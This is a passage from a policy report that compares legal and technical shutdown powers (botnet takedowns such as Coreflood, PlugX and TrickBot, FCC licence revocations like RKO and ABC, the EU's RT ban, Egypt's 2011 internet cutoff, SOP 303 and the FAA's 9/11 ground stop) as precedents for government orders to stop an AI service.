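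None of these botnet operations is known to have caused a failure like the one at mooo.com, which took 84,000 subdomains offline. That is a good answer to the fear that they would break computers. But much of the evidence comes from the agencies that ran the operations, and an owner who never received the notice would not know whom to blame for a fault. In the Coreflood case, Keller admitted that the FBI could not notify every owner.

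Authorities could instead ask owners first, and the Coreflood case gives evidence for and against doing so. The botnet shrank by 95 percent, which the FBI attributed largely to its warnings, according to eWeek's *FBI Begins Disinfecting Coreflood from User PCs*. That suggests many owners will act if someone tells them about an infection. But only 24 victims had agreed to deletion after two months, and owners of computers infected with PlugX typically remained unaware of it despite years of published security research.

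Deleting malware without consent is therefore easiest to defend when warnings have failed and the command removes only the malware. The 2026 router operation is harder to justify on those grounds because agents also changed the owners' settings and gathered evidence. An order to delete an AI model from private computers would be even harder to justify. Almost nobody wants to keep PlugX, but the owner of an AI model probably installed it on purpose and may have built a business on it.

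### How operators rebuild

Botnet operators who remain free can try to replace the servers that a court order shuts down, as the operators of TrickBot, malware that ransomware gangs used, did. In October 2020 Microsoft obtained an ex parte order from a federal court in Virginia and began disabling TrickBot's servers with help from hosting companies and internet providers. It had identified 69 core servers and got 62 of them shut down. The operators tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft got all but one of those shut down. By 18 October it reported that it had eliminated 94 percent of TrickBot's infrastructure.

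TrickBot survived its takedown and helped to bring back another botnet, Emotet. In November 2021, ten months after police had taken Emotet over, security researchers saw computers infected with TrickBot installing a new version of Emotet. Greig (2026), in *DOJ*, reports that police later took down more of TrickBot's infrastructure in Operation Endgame, a long-running international campaign against malware.

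The same happened more quickly in 2026 with StealC, the password-stealing malware that Microsoft had gone to court against in June. On 12 November, an international coalition dismantled more than 100 servers that StealC was using, according to Greig.

Some botnet operators fight back during a takedown. In 2024 the FBI disrupted a botnet of more than 200,000 consumer devices that hackers working for the Chinese state had used. The hackers tried to stop the FBI and failed, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China*.

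Other botnets have no central server. Sality, a botnet from Russia, infected more than 11 million devices over 23 years. Its infected machines kept lists of one another and passed messages along, so police could not stop it by seizing one server. On 31 August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike used those lists to trick the network into permanently cutting off access to the infected machines, while police seized the botnet's domains (Kapko, 2026, *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*). CrowdStrike called the botnet irrecoverable. The authorities did not name the operator, who may be free to build another.

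### Preparation and execution

Most of the time in these operations goes into secret preparation. Sekoia, a French security company, discovered the PlugX server in September 2023, and French police had control of it by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. The first US warrant came on 28 August. Police work on the Sality operation began in 2017. Investigators have to find the servers, learn which commands the malware accepts, test them and bring in foreign police where the servers are abroad. They avoid publicity because the criminals could change the malware. The FBI gave this reason when it asked the court to delay notice to owners of computers infected with PlugX until 11 January 2025.

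Courts can act very quickly. The court issued the Coreflood order one day after the complaint, and the substitute servers were running on the day of the order. Anthropic also acted quickly when it took its two models offline in June 2026, but it was switching off its own service, so it did not have to find the servers or work out how to control them.

A sinkhole can answer an infected computer almost immediately, but only when that computer next makes contact. A laptop that is switched off for a month will receive its command a month late. This is why the FBI needed nine consecutive PlugX warrants, each for up to 14 days. In December 2024, after almost four months of deletions, an agent told the court that numerous US computers were still infected. The US part of the operation ended when the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025.

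## Revoking broadcast and telecom licences

Television stations and phone companies need a government licence to operate. The time needed to revoke one depends mainly on the procedure the law requires first. In 2013 the Greek government closed its public broadcaster on the same day it announced the closure. In the United States, a dispute over RKO General's television licences lasted more than twenty years.

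### Revocation under section 312

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses American broadcasters. Section 312 of title 47 of the US Code lets it revoke a licence for, among other things, lying in an application or repeatedly breaking its rules. U.S. Code's *Administrative sanctions* gives the procedure:

1. The FCC serves the station's owner with an order to show cause. This lists the matters under inquiry and calls on the owner to explain why the FCC should not revoke the licence.
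2. The owner has at least 30 days before it must appear and give evidence. The FCC may shorten this if "safety of life or property" is involved.
3. The FCC holds a hearing, unless the owner waives it. The FCC has to produce the evidence and bears the burden of proof.
4. If the FCC decides to revoke, it issues an order with its findings, its reasons and the date on which the licence ends.

The safety exception shortens the notice but doesn't remove the hearing, so the FCC has no quick way to revoke a licence from an owner who contests the revocation. The exception is wartime, when the president can take control of transmitters.

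The FCC can also wait until a licence expires, normally after eight years, and refuse to renew it, but this is no faster. If the FCC has serious doubts about a renewal, it must hold a full hearing, and the old licence stays in force until the last appeal is over, as the FCC's *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026) explains. Keeping the licence in force protects stations from a mistaken refusal, since a station that goes silent loses viewers and advertisers. A licence also expires automatically after twelve months of silence under section 312, although the FCC can reinstate it if the owner wins an appeal.

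### RKO General

In 1965 RKO General, a broadcasting company owned by the tyre manufacturer General Tire, applied to renew its licence for KHJ-TV in Los Angeles. A local group, Fidelity Television, applied for the same channel and alleged that General Tire did business with suppliers on the condition that they bought advertising on RKO's stations. Other companies then challenged RKO's renewal in Boston on similar grounds, and the FCC made its decisions on RKO's Los Angeles and New York licences depend on the Boston case.

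An administrative law judge at the FCC decided in 1974 that RKO should keep the Boston station. While the FCC was considering appeals, the US securities regulator began investigating General Tire over bribes and secret accounts. In December 1975 one of the Boston challengers asked the FCC to reopen the case. RKO replied that the charges had no factual basis, but General Tire admitted to widespread misconduct in 1977. The FCC did not act on the request until June 1979.

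In June 1980 the FCC voted 4 to 3 that RKO was unfit to run any of the three stations. The Christian Science Monitor's *US steps up effort to strip RKO General of TV stations* reported that RKO's right to operate them would end on 4 July. RKO appealed, and all three stayed on the air.

In *RKO General, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (Mikva, 1981), the appeals court upheld only the Boston decision, because RKO had concealed its parent's misconduct from the FCC. The court rejected the FCC's other grounds. The agency had judged advertising deals from the early 1960s by a standard it adopted much later. It had also found that RKO knowingly filed false financial reports without holding the required hearing on whether the errors were deliberate. Mikva wrote that the proceeding, which had run for over fifteen years, had "hardly been a model for the administrative process".

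The Boston station, WNAC-TV, signed off for the last time at 1 am on 22 May 1982. A new company began broadcasting on the same channel that morning.

RKO kept its New York licence by moving the station to New Jersey, after Congress passed a law guaranteeing renewal to certain stations that moved to a state that had no such station. In 1987 another administrative law judge, Edward Kuhlmann, ruled against RKO's remaining two television and twelve radio stations. He wrote that no earlier FCC case had involved comparable dishonesty, according to Time's *Turning Off RKO's Licenses*. RKO appealed again, calling the decision "extraordinary in the number of its errors", according to the Los Angeles Times' *RKO Appeals Revocation of Its Broadcast Licenses* (1987).

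The Los Angeles case ended with a settlement in 1988. Fidelity received the licence 23 years after RKO's application and transferred it to Disney, which paid $324 million for the station. RKO received about two thirds of that money, although the FCC's judge had found it unfit to broadcast.

The FCC could move slowly because nobody was in danger while RKO's stations stayed on the air. The dispute was about who should hold a valuable channel, so in Boston another company was ready to take over, and the FCC could remove RKO without taking the channel off the air. A regulator that wants to stop a dangerous system usually has no such replacement.

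### ABC's licences in 2026

The FCC is in a dispute with ABC, Disney's television network. On 28 April 2026 it ordered ABC's eight stations to apply for licence renewal within 30 days, although their renewals were not due to begin until 2028. The order came the day after President Trump called for ABC to fire the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel.

The FCC said it needed the applications for an investigation that began in 2025 into whether Disney's diversity policies discriminated unlawfully. ABC (2026) sued in August, calling the order unprecedented and part of a pressure campaign over Kimmel's remarks. ABC also said such applications usually take months to prepare.

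Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, said on the day of the order that taking away the licences could take years. Each station would get its own proceeding, with public comments, a hearing before an administrative law judge, an appeal to the full commission and then court review. She also said that the FCC bears the burden of proof "at every stage" (Gomez, 2026). That is true of a revocation hearing under section 312, but in a renewal hearing the burden generally falls on the applicant. Calling in a licence for early renewal can therefore put a station in a weaker position than an attempt to revoke it.

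In court, the FCC argued that the review did ABC little harm because the stations could keep broadcasting throughout, even during a court challenge to a refusal. It also argued that only an appeals court could review its licensing decisions, and only once they were final.

Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington rejected the FCC's request to dismiss the suit (Lindsay, 2026, *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order*). On 25 November, AliKhan granted a preliminary injunction that blocked the early review. AliKhan found that ABC was likely to prove retaliation for protected speech and called it "not a close case" (quoted in Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). Butts (2026, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*) reported on 30 November that the FCC plans to appeal.

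None of the eight stations has gone off the air. But a long procedure gives a broadcaster less protection than it seems to if going through it is itself a punishment. Dave Aronberg, a former Florida prosecutor, told Commander that the threat to the licences "may have already done its job" even if no station ever loses one.

### The EU's ban on RT

On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced that the EU would ban the Russian state media outlets RT and Sputnik. The announcement had no legal force. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the ban as Regulation 2022/350 on 1 March. It took effect the next day, taking RT off the air three days after the announcement.

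The Council could move this fast because it amended a 2014 regulation that already imposed sanctions on Russia, rather than starting revocation proceedings in each country. The amendment prohibited operators from broadcasting the listed channels or helping others to do so, whether by cable, satellite, internet provider or video platform. It also suspended the channels' licences and distribution contracts.

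The ban did not depend on RT's cooperation. Satellite and cable companies stopped carrying its channels, and internet companies blocked its websites and accounts. Some companies acted before the regulation took effect, including YouTube, which blocked RT's channels across Europe on 1 March. Blocking the websites was less effective than cutting the broadcasts because copies of RT's sites later appeared at new addresses.

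RT France, which held a French broadcasting licence, sued the Council on 8 March. It argued that it should have had a hearing first, that the ban violated its freedom of expression, and that only the French regulator could take it off the air. The EU's General Court dismissed the case on 27 July 2022, in *RT France v Council* (T-125/22).

The General Court held that the Council did not have to notify RT France in advance or hear its side, given the war and the extreme urgency. Waiting would have made the ban less effective. The court also held that the French regulator's powers did not prevent the Council from acting, and that a national regulator could not have achieved the same result across the EU.

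The court accepted that the ban restricted freedom of expression but found it proportionate. The Council had evidence that RT France was under the Russian government's control and had broadcast material justifying the invasion. Milder measures, such as an on-screen warning banner, would not have worked as well. The court also stressed that the ban was temporary and reversible.

That last point has weakened with time. The original ban was due to end on 31 July 2022, four days after the judgment, but the Council has repeatedly extended it. Urgency excused the lack of a hearing in March 2022, but it is a poor reason to extend a ban later without hearing the broadcaster. Still, the judgment is a strong European precedent for acting before a hearing, at least when a government can point to a war and a court reviews the order within months.

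### CGTN and RT in Britain

The United Kingdom had left the EU, so the Council's regulation did not apply there. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, revoked RT's licence on 18 March 2022 with immediate effect. It had opened 29 investigations into the impartiality of RT's war coverage and concluded that the licence holder was not "fit and proper" to broadcast. Its reasons included the company's funding by the Russian state and new Russian laws that made independent reporting on the war a crime.

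By then RT had been off British television for about two weeks. British platforms had received the channel through satellite companies in the EU, and the EU ban had cut that feed. Ofcom's order therefore kept RT from returning by another route, rather than stopping a running signal.

A year earlier, on 4 February 2021, Ofcom had revoked the licence of CGTN, the international news channel of China's state television, while it was still broadcasting. British law requires a licence holder to have editorial control over its channel, and Ofcom found that the company holding CGTN's licence only distributed the channel. CGTN proposed to transfer the licence to another company. Ofcom refused because the Chinese Communist Party ultimately controlled that company, and British law bars political bodies from holding a licence. Television platforms removed the channel after the revocation.

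Ofcom could base the CGTN decision on who controlled the channel, without judging any programme. This avoided much of the free-speech argument that a decision about content would have caused. But the decision took many months of correspondence about the company's structure, and it held only where Ofcom had authority. At first, cable viewers in Germany also lost CGTN, because its distribution there had relied on the British licence. In March the French regulator found that the channel fell under French jurisdiction because it used a French satellite operator. France required no prior licence for such a channel, and CGTN returned to German cable.

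### ERT: off the air in one evening

Late in the afternoon of 11 June 2013, a Greek government spokesman announced that the public broadcaster, ERT, would close that night. Its television channels went off the air before midnight, and about 2,600 people lost their jobs. The government, under pressure from its international lenders to cut public employment, called ERT wasteful.

An emergency decree allowed ministers to close public bodies without a vote in parliament, and two ministers used it to close ERT. They needed no licence proceeding because the state owned the broadcaster. The authorities shut down the transmitters without waiting for ERT's managers or staff to cooperate.

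The government cut ERT's transmitters within a few hours but did not take control of its studios. Journalists and technicians occupied the broadcaster's headquarters near Athens and kept making programmes, which they streamed over the internet. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, relayed the stream on its website and by satellite. Police did not clear the building until November.

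On 17 June, six days after the closure, the president of Greece's highest administrative court suspended the part of the decision that had stopped the broadcasts. The order required public broadcasting to resume until a successor was ready, but it did not reverse ERT's abolition. Only the government could switch the transmitters back on, and the screens stayed black until the government started a temporary channel with other staff on 10 July.

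ERT reopened under a new government exactly two years after its closure. Reversing a shutdown order can therefore take years even if it was carried out in one evening, especially when the order dismisses the staff who ran the system.

### China Telecom Americas and the 60-day wind-down

China Telecom Americas, the US subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned phone company, had sold phone and data services in the United States for nearly two decades. It needed an authorisation under section 214 of the Communications Act, which covers telecom carriers. In April 2020 the Justice Department and other agencies asked the FCC to revoke the authorisation, and the FCC ordered the company to show cause why the FCC should not do so. After an exchange of written arguments, the FCC voted unanimously on 26 October 2021 to revoke it.

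The FCC found that the Chinese government could force the company to spy on or disrupt American communications. It also found that the company had misled US officials and broken security promises made in 2007. The FCC relied on the unclassified record, and said that classified evidence, which the company could not see, further supported its conclusion.

This arrangement lets a regulator use secret evidence without making the whole case depend on it. The company can answer the unclassified part, and a court can uphold the order on that part alone. The company still can't know how much the secret material influenced the officials who read it. But China Telecom Americas knew far more of the case against it than Anthropic did in June 2026, when Anthropic received a letter without specifics.

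The FCC gave the company 60 days from the order's publication to stop the affected services. Such a wind-down period reduces the harm to blameless customers by giving them time to find another provider and move their numbers. The FCC also arranged for a guide in English and Chinese explaining mobile customers' options. The company had to end the service itself because it controlled the accounts and the contracts with other networks.

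China Telecom Americas asked the federal appeals court in Washington for a stay, but the court refused in early December 2021, about a month before the deadline. A year later it upheld the revocation. The company had argued that it deserved a live hearing before a neutral judge, but the court held that notice and the chance to respond in writing were enough, and that the unclassified evidence supported the FCC's decision. RKO's financial reports had required a hearing because that issue depended on what its executives knew and intended. The case against China Telecom Americas rested largely on its ownership and on Chinese law, which could be argued in writing.

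The order applied only to services that needed the authorisation. The company continued to offer some others in the United States, including cloud services and routing internet traffic for other businesses.

A wind-down also weakens the government's legal position, because it is hard to claim that a danger is too urgent for a hearing while allowing the service to run for another two months. Rita Lin's ruling for Anthropic in March 2026 rested partly on a delay of this kind. The FCC avoided this problem by hearing the company's arguments first, but about 21 months passed between the agencies' request and the end of service.

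## Emergency powers over phone and internet networks

The FCC could spend 21 months examining China Telecom Americas' licence because nobody expected an imminent attack. In an emergency, officials may instead want to shut off the network for everyone in a tunnel, a city or a country. Several governments have done this, sometimes within minutes.

### Section 706

The main US law on the subject is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, codified as section 606 of *Title 47* of the U.S. Code. It gives the president separate powers over radio and wire communications.

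| | Radio | Wire |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | war, a threat of war, public peril, disaster or "other national emergency", or the need to preserve US neutrality | a state or threat of war involving the United States |
| What the president may close | any radio station, and devices that could guide navigation from more than five miles away | any "facility or station for wire communication" |
| Time limit | none stated | six months after the war or threat ends, or sooner if Congress sets an earlier date |

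Under either part, the president must first proclaim that the triggering situation exists and must consider the action necessary for national security or defence. The section does not require a judge's approval or a hearing. A standing executive order lets the director of the White House science office exercise most of these powers only after the president has issued the proclamation.

The president's emergency power over telephone and telegraph lines has a narrower trigger than the power over radio because Congress added it in a hurry for one war. On 10 December 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt issued an executive order on the use and control of radio stations, but the 1934 Act gave him no similar power over wire networks. On 18 December a House committee recommended a bill to add that power. The title of its report, House Committee on Interstate and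 Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941), limits the power to "time of war or threatened war". The bill became law in January 1942.

The government must pay "just compensation" if it takes over a station or facility and uses it. An owner who thinks the amount set by the president is too low receives 75 percent of it and can sue for more. The section does not require payment for closing a facility, so an owner whose equipment was shut off but not used would have to argue that the closure was a taking of property under the Constitution, which is a harder case to win.

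A company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $5,000 under the section, although a later sentencing law allows larger fines. Individuals face up to a year in prison, or up to twenty years if they meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

### Whether section 706 could reach a data centre

Section 706 mentions neither computers nor the internet. A president who wanted to use it against an AI service would probably rely on the wire provision and argue that a data centre is a "facility for wire communication". The Act defines wire communication broadly, as the transmission of writing, signals, pictures and sounds by cable, together with the facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". Users of a hosted model send and receive writing over cables, and a data centre contains many routers and other devices that only pass signals along. The president may close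 "any" such facility and have its equipment removed.

An AI company could reply that its servers mainly compute. A model's answer travels by wire, but producing the answer is not transmission. If every building with a networked computer counted as a wire facility, the president could close nearly every office in the country. In 1942, Congress was thinking of telephones and telegraphs. The U.S. Supreme Court has also become reluctant to find powers of vast economic importance in old laws that do not clearly grant them.

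The company's argument is weakest for the data centre's network connections, which easily fit the definition, and much stronger for the chips. An order limited to the connections would still cut off outside users, but the developer's staff could keep running the model inside the building.

The radio provision is easier to invoke, because presidents often declare national emergencies. It also covers "devices capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations", and every computer chip emits some. But for such devices in general, the president may only suspend or amend the FCC's rules, and can make only amendments that the FCC itself could make. The president may close only devices suitable as navigational aids, because the Congress of 1951, which wrote that wording, worried about enemy bombers navigating by American signals. The president could lawfully close phone masts under this provision, but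 that would only stop people from reaching the model by mobile phone.

The executive branch has at times described its powers more broadly than section 706 does. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group in Washington, a 2011 White House report asserted legal authority to control private communications systems in wartime "or other national emergencies". Section 706 does not extend control over wire networks to those other emergencies.

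### Standard Operating Procedure 303

After bombs killed passengers on London's transport system in July 2005, US authorities feared similar attacks in New York and shut off mobile service in four road tunnels there without warning the phone companies or the public. This caused disorder in both government and industry, according to *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, a report by NSTAC, the committee of industry executives that advises the president on telecommunications.

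The committee asked for a procedure through which the government could "speak with one voice". In March 2006 a federal office approved Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303), which covers anything from one tunnel to a whole metropolitan area. As NSTAC describes it, a shutdown goes like this:

1. A state's homeland security adviser, someone the adviser has designated, or the operations centre of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decides that service should stop.
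2. The request goes to the National Coordinating Center, a federal office that works with the phone companies. It asks a prepared series of questions to determine whether the shutdown is necessary.
3. The centre confirms that the request is genuine and notifies the carriers in the area.
4. The carriers turn off their service.
5. Once the shutdown is no longer needed, the centre runs a similar process to restore service.

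The third step protects carriers against impostors. Attackers could easily cut off service across a city if carriers obeyed any caller who claimed to be an official, but an hour spent checking could leave a bomb's trigger working. With a single office confirming requests, a carrier has to verify only that office's identity. An AI developer that received an urgent shutdown order would also have to verify it without dangerous delay.

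SOP 303 is a procedure, not a statute, and creates no power to compel anyone. Midpage, a legal research service, describes the shutdowns under it as voluntary. A carrier could lawfully refuse a request unless the government had some other authority for it, such as section 706. In the terms used for the other cases, SOP 303 provides for delivery but not legal authorisation.

### EPIC v. DHS

The prepared questions are in effect the test for when officials may shut down a city's phone service, and not all of them are public. EPIC requested SOP 303 from DHS in July 2012 under the Freedom of Information Act. DHS first said it could find no such record. After an administrative appeal, it found the document but withheld most of it.

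The government argued that the procedure should stay secret because people planning a bombing could work around it if they knew it. It said they could also copy the verification methods, impersonate the officials involved and have a network switched back on. DHS relied mainly on an exemption for law enforcement records whose release could endanger "any individual".

In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*, Boasberg (2013) ruled for EPIC. The judge accepted that preventing bombings is a law enforcement purpose, but held that an agency must identify the people at risk with some specificity. DHS had pointed to anyone who might be near a bomb, which could include every inhabitant of the United States.

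The federal appeals court in Washington reversed this on 10 February 2015. It found that the words "any individual" did not require the government to know the victims in advance, and reasoned that "the critical emergency itself provides a limit" (Department of Justice, *Elec. Privacy Info. Center v. DHS*, 2015). It sent the case back so that Boasberg could check whether DHS could safely release parts of the document. DHS released more passages that July, and Boasberg required nothing more, according to Kenner's case summary (2017). The Supreme Court declined to hear EPIC's appeal in January 2016.

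The government's argument about impersonation is convincing for passwords and telephone numbers, but less so for the shutdown criteria. A bomber gains little from learning that officials must consider, for example, how many people will lose access to emergency services. Without the criteria, nobody outside government can tell whether a particular shutdown met them. In its policy statement *Mandated service restriction orders (network shutdowns)*, GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, asks governments to issue such orders only in writing, with the legal basis and a record of who authorised them. It accepts that the public may have to wait for an explanation when national security requires it.

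### BART, 11 August 2011

San Francisco's regional rail system, BART, shut off mobile service in 2011 to stop a protest. On 3 July, a BART police officer had shot and killed Charles Hill at a station. Protesters blocked train doors on 11 July, and one climbed on top of a train. BART said the protest disrupted 96 trains. It then learned of plans for another protest on 11 August, in which organisers would direct people on the platforms by phone and text message, so it decided to cut mobile service for up to four hours.

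BART cut off service itself rather than ordering a carrier to do it, and told the phone companies shortly beforehand. Service went off at 4 pm, when the protesters were due to assemble, and came back at 7 pm. EFF counted four affected stations, all underground in the city centre. Phones still worked at street level and at above-ground stations. BART sent more than 120 extra police and staff with radios to the area, and passengers could use courtesy phones on the platforms and intercoms on the trains. BART said it received no reports of passenger emergencies during those three hours.

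BART argued that it had prevented dangerous overcrowding beside an electrified rail, and that nobody has a free speech right to protest on a platform reserved for ticketed passengers. The danger was real, but the shutdown also cut off phone service for every passenger who had nothing to do with the protest, and three hours without incident is weak evidence that cutting off emergency calls is safe.

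EFF and other groups asked the FCC to declare the shutdown unlawful. In December BART adopted a policy that allows interruptions only in "extraordinary circumstances", such as a threat to detonate a bomb by phone. The FCC's chairman, Julius Genachowski, praised the policy, promised guidance and said there would be a "high bar" for interruptions (Next TV, *FCC to Provide Guidance on Cell Phone Service Interruptions*). The ACLU thought BART could not have justified the August shutdown under the new policy.

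The following March, the FCC published *Commission Seeks Comment on Certain Wireless Service Interruptions* (2012), which raised but did not settle the questions of who may request a shutdown, whether carriers must comply, and what authority the FCC has over the matter.

The California Legislature went further in *Assembly Bill No. 1034* (2017), which replaced an earlier statute and bars state and local bodies from interrupting a communication service to protect public safety or prevent crime without a court order. The judge may decide without hearing the other side (ex parte), but must find probable cause that someone is using or will use the service unlawfully, and that serious and immediate danger will follow if the service is not interrupted. The interruption must also be narrowly tailored and leave people "ample alternative means of communication".

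In an extreme emergency, officials may shut down service without a court order if there is immediate danger of death or great bodily injury and no time to get one. They must then apply for an order within six hours if possible, and within 24 at the latest. If they take longer than six hours, they must explain the delay under penalty of perjury. Customers can go to court to have their service restored, and a carrier that relied on the order in good faith has a complete defence against lawsuits. If a shutdown affects everyone in an area, the order goes to the governor's emergency office, which decides whether to ask the federal government to carry it out.

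This is a good model for an emergency order, because officials can act within minutes but must go before a judge the next day. The statute would not apply to a chatbot, though, because it covers only services that connect to the public telephone network and must offer emergency calls.

### Egypt, January 2011

Late on 27 January 2011, during protests against President Hosni Mubarak, the Egyptian government ordered the country's internet providers to disconnect. Vodafone, which ran one of the mobile networks, said Egyptian law required it to comply with the authorities' orders.

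The providers used a method called route withdrawal. The internet consists of thousands of separately run networks, and each one announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses, or prefixes, it can deliver traffic to. The neighbours pass the announcement on, using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), until routers worldwide have a path. When a network withdraws its announcement, routers delete the path and can no longer deliver traffic to those addresses, although the computers there stay on. Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*, point out that the alternative, powering down or unplugging equipment, usually requires someone to be on site.

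Because announcements are public, outsiders could see Egypt disappear from the internet. The times below are two hours behind Egyptian time. They come from RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe (*Analysis of Egyptian Internet outage 27th January*); CircleID (*Internet in Egypt Offline*, 2011); the monitoring company Renesys (quoted in *Egypt Leaves the Internet (Renesys blog)*, 2011); and Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship (a summary of the Dainotti study).

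| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January, 20:30 | Activity on Egyptian routes starts to rise | RIPE NCC |
| 22:12 | Mass withdrawal begins; about 2,500 of 2,928 visible prefixes go within 20 minutes | Lantern |
| 22:28 | The network of the government's own website disappears | CircleID |
| 22:34 | Renesys sees about 3,500 routes vanish almost at once | *Egypt Leaves the Internet (Renesys blog)* |
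| 23:30 | 176 prefixes remain | Lantern |
| 31 January, 20:46 | The routes of the stock exchange and two national banks go too | Lantern |
| 2 February, 09:29 | Routes start to return | Lantern |
| 09:56 | More than 2,500 prefixes are back | Lantern |

The counts differ because the observers watched from different places and counted different things, but the observers agree that most of the shutdown took well under an hour. Andree Toonk, who developed one of the monitoring tools, said that the shutdown needed only simple changes to router settings and probably took minutes, according to Computerwoche's *How Egypt pulled its Internet plug*. Reconnecting the country was about as quick once the government allowed it, after five and a half days.

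One provider, Noor Data Networks, at first seemed unaffected. It still announced 83 routes, and according to Lantern, the same number served the stock exchange and the two banks until the evening of 31 January. Cowie (2011) noted on the first night, in *Egypt Leaves the Internet*, that the fibre-optic cables carrying traffic between Europe and Asia through Egypt also kept working. The government could spare particular customers because their provider had its own routes, but it could not have used this method to spare a hospital that shared a provider with everyone else.

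Egypt could do this easily because few companies controlled its international connections. All the undersea cable links ended in one building, the Ramses Exchange, which belonged to the state telecom company. An American president would have to deal with far more private networks and cable landing points.

The OECD estimated the shutdown's direct cost at about $90 million, or $18 million a day. The estimate left out sales lost by businesses that depended on the internet, such as tourism and call centres, so the real cost was higher. Dainotti and colleagues write that the shutdown did not quell the protests and may even have brought more people onto the streets. Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

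### Iran in 2026

Iran's government cut most of the country off from the global internet on 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests, and did so again after war broke out at the end of February. Unlike Egypt, Iran left most of its ordinary (IPv4) routes in the world's routing tables during the January shutdown, but traffic over them fell to almost nothing.

That pattern suggests packet filtering, in which routers or firewalls still have the route but discard the traffic. Filtering is harder to detect from outside because the routing tables look normal. Observers have to measure the traffic itself or send test messages and check for replies. Libya appears to have tried filtering in 2011 before withdrawing its routes, according to Dainotti and colleagues.

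Filtering lets a government make exceptions for single users or sites. Iran has also spent years building a domestic network that can run without the outside world. Some local services, including banking, came back while most people still could not reach foreign sites, and approved users kept a connection. This makes a shutdown less damaging to the state, and probably makes long ones more tempting.

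### Cutting a network to stop one program

A network shutdown works best against something that needs a message from outside at a particular moment. A caller cannot set off a bomb wired to a mobile phone if the call does not get through. Malware such as Coreflood cannot receive new instructions if it cannot reach its server. An AI agent on someone's laptop would also stop if the shutdown cut it off from the data centre running its model.

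Cutting the network does not stop a program that has everything it needs on the local machine. Egypt's internet shutdown in January 2011 did not require anyone to switch off a computer, and software that did not need a foreign connection could keep running. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model would also keep running. A hosted model would lose its users inside the affected area but continue serving everyone else, so cutting the network can only be one part of an AI shutdown.

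A shutdown also cuts off the phones of the people who have to deal with the emergency. By 2012 about 70 percent of calls to the US emergency number, 911, came from mobile phones, according to the FCC. The FCC asked carriers whether they could block everything except 911 calls. But CDT, a digital rights group, argued in its comments to the FCC that vital communication in an emergency goes well beyond 911. People also need to call relatives, doctors and colleagues. The Congressional Research Service's *Cellular Network Outage Reporting and Restoration During Disasters* (2025) describes communications as critical for first responders and public officials in a disaster, and the FCC requires carriers to coordinate to restore service quickly afterward. A deliberate shutdown would deprive those responders of the service that the FCC's rules are meant to protect.

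Payments are just as vulnerable to a shutdown. Egypt's government presumably left the stock exchange and the two banks connected at first because it knew how much damage disconnecting them would do. But customers whose own connections are down can make little use of a bank that is still online.

The ACLU argued in its comments on the BART case that if police have to shut off an entire network to reach one phone, they have probably not met the standard for a shutdown. A bomb about to explode in a tunnel might be an exception, since the shutdown would be brief and cover a small area. To cut off a program that could be running on any of a million machines, officials would have to disconnect a whole country and keep it disconnected, and the program might still be running when service was restored.

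## Immediate stop orders in aviation, nuclear power and federal computing

In a few fields, a regulator can order an operator to stop, and the operator starts doing so at once. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has this power over aircraft, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) over reactors, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) over equipment on the networks of civilian government agencies.

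### Clearing the sky on 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, after hijackers had flown airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, the FAA ordered every civil aircraft over the United States to land. It had never done so before. The times below are Eastern time. They come from the National Archives' *Shutting Down the Sky* (2021); the aviation news outlet AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001); the official inquiry's *The 9/11 Commission Report*; and a NASA description quoted in Snopes' *Does This Video Show US Air Traffic on Sept. 11, 2001?*

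| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8:46 | The first hijacked airliner hits the World Trade Center | National Archives |
| 9:06 | The FAA holds departures that would enter New York's airspace | Snopes |
| 9:26 | FAA administrator Jane Garvey holds all departures nationwide, by spoken order | AIN |
| 9:29 | Garvey signs the written version | AIN |
| 9:37 | A third airliner hits the Pentagon | National Archives |
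| 9:42 | Ben Sliney, national operations manager at the FAA's Command Center, orders all aircraft to land at the nearest airport | 9/11 Commission |
| 11:06 | The FAA issues a formal advisory suspending operations in US airspace | National Archives |
| 12:16 | The airspace is clear of commercial and private flights | National Archives |

The orders of 9:06 and 9:26 were ground stops, which keep aircraft from taking off. The FAA often uses a ground stop at a single airport during a storm. The nationwide ground stop kept the number of aircraft in the air from growing, but those already flying would have continued to their destinations, some for hours. Sliney ordered them to land, and about 4,500 aircraft did so without an accident in just over two and a half hours, nearly 30 a minute.

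The order needed no judge's approval or written document because federal law already put the FAA in charge of the airspace, and pilots must follow a controller's instructions except in an emergency. Pilots heard the order from the controllers they were already talking to. Controllers had landed much of the traffic by the time the formal advisory came out, 84 minutes after Sliney's spoken order. Accounts still differ on some details, including the time of the order to land, which Garvey told Congress went out at 9:45.

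That existing radio contact also let the FAA deliver the order quickly. Each airliner was on the frequency of one of the FAA's 17,500 controllers, so thousands of pilots could receive the order at nearly the same time. They had little reason to suspect an impostor, unlike a phone company that gets an unexpected call asking it to cut off a city.

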